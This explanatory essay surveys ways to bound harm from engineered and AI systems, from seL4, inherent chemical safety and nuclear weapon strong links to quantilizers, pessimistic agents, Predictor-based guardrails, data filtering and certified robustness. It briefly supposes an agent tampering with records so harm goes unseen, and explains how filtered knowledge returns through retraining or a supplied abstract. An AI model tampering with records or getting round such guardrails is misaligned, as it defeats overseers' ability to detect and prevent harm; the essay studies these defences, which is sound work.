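A proof that the program never uses anything outside the table would have been correct about the program's results. But the processor briefly read the secret, which affected how long later operations took. The proof that seL4 can keep information from passing between parts of a system didn't cover timing, so it gave no protection against Spectre on vulnerable processors. None of the theorems turned out to be false, and the processors had returned the results their manuals specified. The manuals described what each instruction does but left out most of what affects its timing. Chips had relied on such guesses for more than twenty years before anyone published the attack. The seL4 developers have since worked on ways to clear or divide the caches so that programs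 can't use timing to get information about one another.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Some researchers argue that it is impossible to prove that the most capable AI systems are safe. Their argument begins with the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and would stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

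In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best human minds. They describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs another program and then harms people, so it causes harm only if the other program stops. A perfect test for harmful programs could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

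In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge accept the original paper's mathematics but reject its conclusion. They compare the problem to proving theorems. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers need a proof only about the program they are building, not a test that works on every program, and they can design the program to make that proof easier to find. They can also design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

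Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that people have verified restricted kinds of programs, such as train-scheduling software, but they think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to be too general for such methods.

seL4 suggests that generality is less of an obstacle than they think. It runs whatever programs its users load, and one of those could be HaltHarm. The theorem about permissions still holds, because the kernel doesn't need to predict what a program will do. It checks each request when the program makes it. Suppose HaltHarm controlled the chemical plant, and its way of harming people was to open valves A and B together. Nobody has a general method for finding out whether it will ever try, but the interlock would refuse if it did.

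Alfonseca and colleagues also set the controller the unusually hard task of blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. A cautious controller could instead work like an approved list and block any program that it can't show to be harmless. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but it implies that a controller that always reaches a decision and never lets a harmful program through must sometimes block a harmless one.

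CSER concedes that AI systems may still be too complex to predict in practice, and this is a more serious problem than undecidability. HaltHarm contains an explicit instruction that harms people, so the proof doesn't have to define harm. An AI system that answers questions has no such instruction. Whether a paragraph about chemistry harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next. To prove that the system is harmless, researchers would need to define harm precisely and describe mathematically how the world responds to the system's output, as some proof-based plans for AI propose to do.

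The seL4 team also designed their kernel with the proof in mind. Developers of today's leading AI systems instead train a neural network without fully specifying what it should do, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. For now, it is more realistic to prove something about a small program that sits between the AI system and the outside world and decides which of its requests to carry out. Such a proof could show that the program never carries out a forbidden request, but the AI system might still do harm with permitted ones.

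## How do engineers remove a danger instead of guarding against each cause?

An interlock can keep two dangerous chemicals apart, but both are still in the plant, and a cracked pipe could mix them without any valve moving. Engineers can sometimes do without one of the chemicals, or keep so little of it that a leak can't do much damage, an approach they call inherent safety. A chemical can't escape from a plant that doesn't contain it, so removing it prevents every escape, whatever the cause. Hashing passwords works similarly, because it stops any thief from reading them directly out of a file.

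Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, set out the idea in a 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak", which he published the next year. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), he asked why plants stored large amounts of flammable and toxic material. He wanted engineers to try to eliminate a hazard before adding equipment and procedures to control it. In 1974, a leak at a plant in Flixborough, England, had exploded and killed 28 people. The process there converted only 6 percent of what went in, so the plant had to keep recycling the other 94 percent, which meant a large amount could leak.

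### A hundred tons or a few kilograms

In December 1984, a tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. The gas killed thousands of people. The plant had refrigeration to keep the tank cool, a system to treat escaping gas, and a flare to burn it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* lists outages of all three among the root causes. The plant also had an emergency water spray, but it could only knock down gas near the ground.

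More alarms and valves might have helped, but the plant would have had to maintain them too. It was losing money and its managers were reluctant to pay for safety, so the added equipment could have ended up disabled for the same reason as the existing equipment.

Kletz argued in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that the plant didn't need to store methyl isocyanate, an intermediate it made from other chemicals and then turned into pesticide. Storing it was convenient, but if workers had used it as they made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. The National Research Council notes that the plant wasn't making any methyl isocyanate at the time of the accident, so without storage there would have been almost none to leak, whatever the cause.

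However, a process is "inherently safer" only with respect to a particular hazard. A plant can avoid storing methyl isocyanate by using it as soon as it is made, but the usual way to make it requires phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Replacing a chemical can also introduce a new danger, and storing less of one can move the danger elsewhere. If a factory replaces a large tank with daily deliveries, for example, people along the road take on some of the risk.

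### Bombs in burning aircraft

Designers of early American nuclear weapons used a similar method. Crews kept a capsule of nuclear material separate from the rest of the bomb and inserted it at the last moment, often in flight (Plummer and Greenwood, *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, 1998). When a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion because the capsule wasn't in the bomb.

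As the Cold War intensified, the military wanted weapons it could use immediately, and assembly took too long. Designers put the nuclear material inside the weapons permanently, so they needed another way to prevent an accidental explosion.

American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and the other broke apart on the ground. In 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and the chemical explosives in two of its bombs exploded on impact. In 1968, a fire destroyed four weapons after a crash near Thule, Greenland. None of the accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but the accidents at Palomares and Thule spread radioactive material over a wide area.

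Many early safety switches ran on 28 volts from the aircraft's power supply. Engineers used fault trees and large tables of probabilities to estimate how likely an accidental detonation was. They assumed, for instance, that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon and that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Burnt insulation behaves unpredictably, and a fire can fairly easily put 28 volts across a safety switch. Engineers also modeled one kind of damage at a time, although a crash can combine impact, crushing, fire and stray electricity.

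In 1968, Carl Walske, the Defense Department official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear detonation. It could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident. Engineers needed a weapon whose response they could predict without knowing the details of the accident, because they could hardly support such figures by guessing how solder would melt.

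### Two locks and a part that melts

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the firing and safety systems of American nuclear weapons, based its answer on three principles.

**Isolation** means putting the parts that are critical for a nuclear detonation behind a barrier that keeps out any kind of energy strong enough to cause one. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but useless, so the barrier has an opening, which a device called a strong link keeps shut.

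**Incompatibility** means that the signal that opens the strong link must be unlike anything an accident would produce. The strong link is a rugged mechanical lock, and its combination is often a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possibilities. If a damaged circuit sent a thousand random sequences a second, a lock that allowed unlimited attempts would open after about five hours on average. Most strong links therefore jam after one wrong pulse. Real faults don't produce evenly random pulses, so engineers also choose sequences that natural signals are unlikely to match. Weapons typically have two strong links with different combinations. In the first generation, one needed a signal indicating human intent and the other a signal indicating the weapon's trajectory. The trajectory alone can't distinguish a deliberate release from an accident, because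 a bomb falls in much the same way whether the crew drops it or the aircraft breaks up.

**Inoperability** protects against accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Designers choose a part that the weapon can't detonate without and make it fail early. This weak link is often a capacitor, which stores the electricity that fires the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so a fuel fire ruins it before the barrier or the strong links fail.

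Together, these principles cover every fire, whatever started it and whichever wires it burns, as long as the weak link fails at a lower temperature than the strong links and barrier. If the fire never gets hot enough to destroy the barrier, the barrier keeps stray energy out. If it does get that hot, it has already destroyed the weak link.

This reasoning holds only if the parts heat up together. In the first generation, the capacitor wasn't always close to the strong links, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have damaged a strong link first. Designers also found that an accident might expose the cables between the firing system and the detonators, which would bypass the locks, so they added a strong link at the detonator that holds a small explosive pellet out of line until the right signal arrives. Brewer, a Sandia engineer, emphasizes safety layers that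 fail from independent causes, but weapons have little room inside, and the two strong links don't always have separate weak links.

The locks don't help if an impact sets off the chemical explosive directly, as happened at Palomares. For this case, Walske's criteria set a separate requirement that if the explosive detonated at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Meeting this limit depends on the design of the nuclear parts, and the chemical explosion can still scatter plutonium.

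The locks also open for anyone who can send the right signals, whether or not the order is legitimate. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats safety, security and use control as separate disciplines. The principles also protect only the weapons that use them. In 1998, the oldest weapons in the American stockpile still had no strong links of this kind, and some had no space for them. Sandia's independent safety reviewers listed where a new weapon departed from the principles instead of rating it good or acceptable, which gave officials something more specific to argue about than a single probability.

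### A reactor with its pumps off

A nuclear reactor has to contain fuel, so engineers can't remove the source of heat, but they can choose materials that make the chain reaction die down when the core gets too hot. Most reactors also have an automatic shutdown, or scram, which inserts control rods to stop the reaction. On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho tested whether a small reactor would stay safe without one.

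Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) used metal fuel in a large pool of liquid sodium and produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests run on the same day, both from full power. In the first, the engineers turned off the main coolant pumps and bypassed the emergency shutdowns (scrams) that would normally respond. In the second, they stopped the flow that carried heat from the sodium pool to the steam plant. Both times, the core heated up and expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died down. The operators didn't intervene, no scram occurred, and the core was undamaged.

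Allowing for uncertainty, the engineers predicted that the metal casing around the fuel could reach 802°C in the first test if the pumps took 95 seconds to stop, or 672°C if they took 300 seconds. The usual limit was 715°C, so to show that the fuel could withstand higher temperatures for a short time, they heated it first in furnaces and then inside the reactor until it failed. Sodium temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with the predictions.

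Engineers measure how strongly conditions favour the chain reaction in units called dollars. In the second test, EBR-II's fuel cooled as the reactor went from full power to zero, which added 0.30 dollars and so worked against the shutdown. Each extra degree Fahrenheit in the sodium entering the core subtracted 0.004 dollars, so the sodium had to warm by 0.30 ÷ 0.004 = 75°F, or about 42°C, to shut the reactor down. The required warming doesn't depend on why the heat stopped leaving. A failed valve, pump or controller in the steam plant can't do worse than block the flow completely, so one test covered all of these failures.

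Engineers could also approach the dangerous test gradually. They ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 16.7 percent of full power, and compared the results with their predictions. This answered an earlier objection that nobody could prove inherent safety by experiment without risking the reactor.

But the tests covered only failures of cooling. The engineers switched off the motors that moved the control rods, because a rod sliding out could have overpowered the natural shutdown. They also kept a special scram triggered by high temperatures. It wasn't needed, but their calculations showed that it would have been if the pumps had stopped too quickly at high power. A core with oxide fuel, which most power reactors use, would respond less well, because oxide conducts heat poorly and runs hotter.

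A reactor's physics also does not always reduce its power. Touran (2022) describes a 1955 experiment on EBR-I, the predecessor of EBR-II, to investigate unexpected changes in the chain reaction. Power rose faster than expected, the operator pressed the button for a slow shutdown instead of a fast one, and the core melted. In the Chernobyl reactor, boiling coolant could increase the power. The disaster there came three weeks after the EBR-II tests, according to the US Department of Energy.

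### Models that never read the papers

AI developers can try something similar by leaving dangerous material out of a language model's training data. A model trained without text about dangerous viruses should contain less information for anyone to extract, however cleverly they ask. This would be most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes evidence that this training often suppresses an ability without removing it, so a little more training can bring it back.

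In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch on filtered text. They filtered out biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, and the strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. Another version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

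The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They scored no better than chance on the targeted biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a poorer test, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models with earlier safeguards. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the targeted biology.

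The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could run it for longer. They think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing time, but they didn't establish how much of it an attacker would need.

An attacker may not have to retrain the model. The filtered models did well on questions about the missing biology when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and an AI agent that can search the web could find such an abstract. In Kletz's terms, this brings the chemical back into the plant. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, but none of the defences withstood retraining and an abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information could read it without the model. That is a good answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a project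 in which the model combines many sources and explains them.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Removing toxic text hasn't reliably made models harder to provoke into toxic replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering is a poor way to prevent deception or other harmful tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

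Later researchers have tried to make the removal more thorough:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so less useful text is lost. For the largest models tested, filtering out medical text slowed learning in that field by a factor of about 7,000 in computing.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) concentrates unwanted knowledge in certain parameters and then erases them. This copes better than filtering when some dangerous text has the wrong label.
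- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the text and also train the model to get worse at predicting medical material. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much retraining text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

These methods make the knowledge harder to recover, but not impossible. They also depend on someone deciding which text is dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* uses a list of forbidden terms, so a document that avoids them gets through. An inspector can check that a chemical tank is empty, but nobody can read the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for each model and confirm that a more capable model couldn't work out the missing facts from what remains.

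## Can the harm an AI system does be bounded without listing the harms?

Nobody can confirm that a capable model lacks every dangerous ability, so some researchers try to limit how much harm a system is likely to do with whatever abilities it has. The simplest such design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper.

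Taylor wanted an alternative to systems that always take the action with the highest score. If the score leaves out something people care about, such a system may sacrifice it. For example, a program meant to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because its score counts only money. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect score causes a catastrophe unless the score contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can still improve on the present with the same kind of score.

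### The best one percent

A quantilizer limits how hard the system pursues its score. It starts with a trusted source of possible actions, such as what a competent person might do in the same situation, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

Suppose the source takes some action with probability p. If the quantilizer keeps the best 1 percent of the source's actions, each of them becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. In general, for every action:

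quantilizer's probability ≤ p / q

Now give every action a hidden cost, which can be any number that isn't negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all the actions gives a bound on harm:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ source's expected cost / q

The bound holds even if no one specifies the harm, which could be lost money, deaths or something no one has thought of.

The bound also explains why the quantilizer chooses at random. If a system made even one action more than 1/q times as likely as the source does, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the bound would fail. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action therefore has no useful bound, since the source might take that action only once in a billion tries. Among systems that keep the bound however harm is distributed across actions, none gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

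The bound requires that hidden harm never be negative, because hidden benefits could cancel out harms in the source's average. If half of the source's actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good, the average harm is zero, and so is 1/q times that average. But the quantilizer might keep only harmful actions, which would do 100 units of harm each. *When to use quantilization* points out that for general tasks, where actions can have enormous unseen effects in both directions, only imitating the source keeps the losses bounded. Quantilizing is more promising for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and unseen effects are mostly bad.

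### Ten thousand choices

The guarantee weakens quickly with use. If the source has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each time it acts, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent has at most a one-in-10,000 chance per choice. After 10,000 choices, the upper bound on the total chance reaches 100 percent, so it no longer guarantees anything. The source itself would have about a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the same number of choices.

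Even this calculation assumes that the source's risk stays at one in a million whatever the quantilizer did earlier. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its source is a coin toss. At q = 50 percent, the program can choose either action every time. Twenty coin tosses produce a given sequence of orders about once in a million tries, but the quantilizer could produce it every time. If that sequence triggers a disaster in some other computer, the quantilizer has made the disaster about a million times as likely, although it never made any single order more than twice as likely. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead of separate steps, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once, but the system then usually gains less.

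Developers already use something close to a quantilizer when they have a language model write N answers and a second model, the reward model, pick the best. However inaccurate the reward model is, no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was from the language model alone. But this limit is loose when N is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses answers that score high without being good, a problem when the reward model is accurate only for typical answers. It subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, and the penalty grows as the answer becomes less typical. This works if the penalty is large enough to cancel the reward model's errors, which is harder to guarantee than the factor of N.

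### The pessimist and its mentor

A quantilizer can be dangerous if the source it samples actions from is dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious about anything new. The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps many models of how the world might work, each weighted by its probability given the agent's observations. It takes the models in order of weight, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds a set level, β, such as 95 percent. It then scores every plan by the lowest reward that any of those models predicts, and follows the plan with the highest score.

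The agent also has a mentor, who can be a person or a program already known to be safe. If every plan has a worst case of zero, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers at other times, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers can't define that event. Their proof uses a second model that matches the true model of the world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't favour either model, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If β, which sets the agent's pessimism, is high enough, the agent always takes the second model into account. Every plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent chooses something else or defers to its mentor.

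Let w be the weight the agent gives the true model at the start, and let c be the twin's weight as a fraction of the true model's. Then:

chance that the agent ever causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, unlike the quantilizer's, but it can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in 1,000 and c is one in 100, keeping the chance below 1 percent requires a β of 99.99999 percent. If the mentor acts first for long enough to raise the true model's weight to one half, a β of 99.995 percent is enough.

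The event could be "any catastrophe", which would cover the whole scenario space. But c depends on the event, and nobody can calculate it for an event they can't describe. The theorem shows that some level of pessimism is enough, but the designers can't use it to check whether they have reached that level.

The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, and that a program could recognize the event within set limits on time and memory. The mentor has to be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't rule out catastrophes the mentor causes.

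The agent avoids new events whether they are good or bad, so it might be as reluctant to release the first cure for a disease as the first engineered plague. But if the mentor causes a harmless event and rewards continue, the agent can dismiss the twin that predicted zero reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. They don't say how long this takes, and building the agent would require far too much computation except with very simple sets of models.

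### The cautious member of the committee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use weighted models to decide whether to block a particular action. They compare the models, which they call theories, to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all members are equally credible, the highest estimate of harm from any of them is a safe upper limit. If some are more credible than others, the limit should reflect that.

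Suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The weighted average is about 2.8 percent. Bengio and colleagues instead set the limit at the 20 percent predicted by theory B, which has the largest product in the last column.

This limit is valid once the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its weight is no larger, so its predicted chance of harm can't be smaller. If C is true in the example, the agent hasn't yet seen enough evidence to give C the largest weight, and the limit of 20 percent is much too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will have the largest weight after enough independent observations from the same source, provided its starting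 weight wasn't zero, but they don't calculate how many are needed.

An AI system's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations usually aren't independent, and the true theory may never dominate. Bengio and colleagues also study this case. One way to get a limit uses an inequality from the proof about pessimistic agents, under which the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below 1 percent of its starting value is at most 1 percent. If that theory started at one in 1,000, a guardrail could set its limit on harm at the highest estimate from any theory with a weight above one in 100,000. This limit would be 99 percent reliable, but a single absurdly alarmist theory with that much weight would block a harmless action.

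Developers would need data that carries information about harm, though they wouldn't need to write a rule that defines it. Bengio and colleagues leave producing that data to future work. An agent might also interfere with the records so that no harm appears to have happened. And if no theory on the committee is true, the theories that best predict the observations will tend to get the most weight, but they could still be wrong about a kind of harm that has never occurred.

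### An AI system that only predicts

This approach to estimating harm is part of Scientist AI, a larger proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its central component is a Predictor, a powerful model that estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. The Predictor can supervise an AI agent that does have goals. For example, when the agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a guardrail can block the installation if the risk is too high.

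*AI Safety* (2026) describes how developers would train the Predictor. The training data would present a company's claim that its product is safe as evidence that the company made the claim, and the Predictor would have to judge separately whether the product is safe. Developers wouldn't reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions, because doing so could teach it to influence events.

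*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For harmful actions to get past the guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare among untrained models and that training doesn't directly encourage them. The paper argues that they are rare but doesn't prove it, so the conclusion depends on that argument. Misleading data could also teach the Predictor to consistently underestimate one kind of harm, so the assumptions about training would have to rule this out. Even a safe Predictor could become part of a dangerous system if someone connected it to an agent without adequate guardrails.

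### A model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which results are unacceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The guarantee has to cover all future effects that matter to the specification.

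Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the world model should allow for more than can really happen, so that it doesn't have to predict everything exactly. For example, suppose a warehouse robot must never touch a person while it is moving. Its world model might assume that people can run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. If the robot needs half a second and half a metre to stop, a person can cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot is safe if it starts braking whenever someone comes within 2 metres. Nobody has to predict why a person might run towards it. But the guarantee fails if someone runs faster or the sensor misses them, and it doesn't cover a shelf that the robot knocks over.

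Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees won't extend to much of the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules from which a computer could prove what will happen. Even with complete rules, people would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

Deliberately generous models answer this objection well for the warehouse robot, because human running speed has a simple limit, but they work poorly for an AI system that designs DNA sequences. A model that allowed for every effect a new sequence might have would probably have to treat almost every useful sequence as dangerous. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling biology well enough for such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports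 using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

Supporters reply that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. The physicist Max Tegmark gives an example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted the method it had learned as ordinary computer code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He argues that selling artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative safety bound should be illegal, as selling drugs without one is. But addition has an exact definition, and easier proofs would not supply the missing rules and measurements that Dickson describes.

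### From power grids to software

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59 million. The programme began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

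ARIA has since stopped a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, and explained why in a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities the team would have developed, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that his successor, Nora Ammann, published in May 2026, also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

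ARIA cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Earlier projects on physical systems continue, including one that built mathematical models of how drugs move through supply chains. Software is a sensible place to start because programmers write down its rules. The seL4 kernel had already withstood attacks by professional testers as part of a helicopter's computer system. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in autumn 2026 ARIA was still accepting applications for more projects.

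Ammann wants AI to search for certificates that a small, trusted program can check. One kind of certificate assigns a number to every state of a machine. The number starts below a threshold, no permitted change can raise it past that threshold, and every dangerous state has a number above it. This extends invariants to machines whose state changes smoothly, such as a power grid. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. They still have to trust the model of the machine and the definition of danger. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares the model with the machine's behaviour as it runs, which could catch some modelling errors before they cause harm.

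Simpler guarantees already work for AI agents that use software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tests programs that check an agent's requests much as the interlock checks commands to the valves. One of the original tools cancels an airline ticket if the agent supplies the ticket number. The safer version also requires the customer's identity and refuses if the ticket belongs to someone else. But these checks cover only rules that a program can apply exactly, which excludes rules like "don't mislead the customer".

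### A certificate for a picture

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studies a defence for image classifiers. Unlike the defences that attackers broke, this one comes with a numerical certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each one, and returns the most common label.

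The certificate gives a distance within which no change to the picture can alter that answer. To measure the distance between two pictures, we square the change in every colour value, add the squares and take the square root. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the most common label appears on a fraction p of the noisy copies, the certified distance is:

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A fraction p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified distance is about 0.64.

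Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Two clouds with σ = 0.5 whose centres are 0.64 apart overlap so much that if a classifier gives a label to 90 percent of the copies in one, it must give that label to at least half of the copies in the other. This is true of any classifier, however the attacker found the change, so the guarantee covers future attacks as well as known ones, as long as they stay within that distance.

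That distance is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of about 1.7. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, raising every colour value by 1/255 is a change of about 1.5. A person would still recognise the picture after either change, and the classifier may well still label it correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover either one.

Designers can extend the distance by adding more noise, but too much noise hides what is in the picture. They also have to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, which also limits the distance they can certify. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the certified distance with σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9 at 99.9 percent confidence. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still have that label certified.

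Researchers have extended certificates to other attacks and systems. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) covers attackers who change the labels in a classifier's training data. *C-SafeGen* (2026) proposes certified safety for language models' text, with guardrails that check claims as the text appears.

Harm is harder to bound for language because the size of a change to a text is a poor measure of its danger. Changing one digit in a drug dose can kill a patient, while rewording the whole page may do no harm. A certificate for text therefore needs another way to recognize harm, and its guarantee can be no more reliable than that method.

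The quantilizer's bound covers more kinds of harm because it doesn't depend on recognizing any of them. But it is useful only if someone knows how often the trusted source would cause a catastrophe, and a chance of one in a million per action is very hard to establish by testing.

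## What can testing show about failures nobody has seen?

A tester can count a failure without knowing what caused it. When a program crashes, the tester records the crash whether it came from a known bug, a faulty chip or something nobody has thought of. So a long run without failures is evidence about the whole range of scenarios, including those nobody has listed.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies:

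(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call the formula the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 runs without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that this system's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

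The limits that physicists derived from the survival of the Earth and the Sun follow the same rule. To show that a quantilizer's source causes a catastrophe less than once in a million actions, its designers would need three million runs without a failure. One failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

### Three billion hours

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, supporting that target would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the target isn't excessive. Even if a critical system met it exactly, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure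 in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

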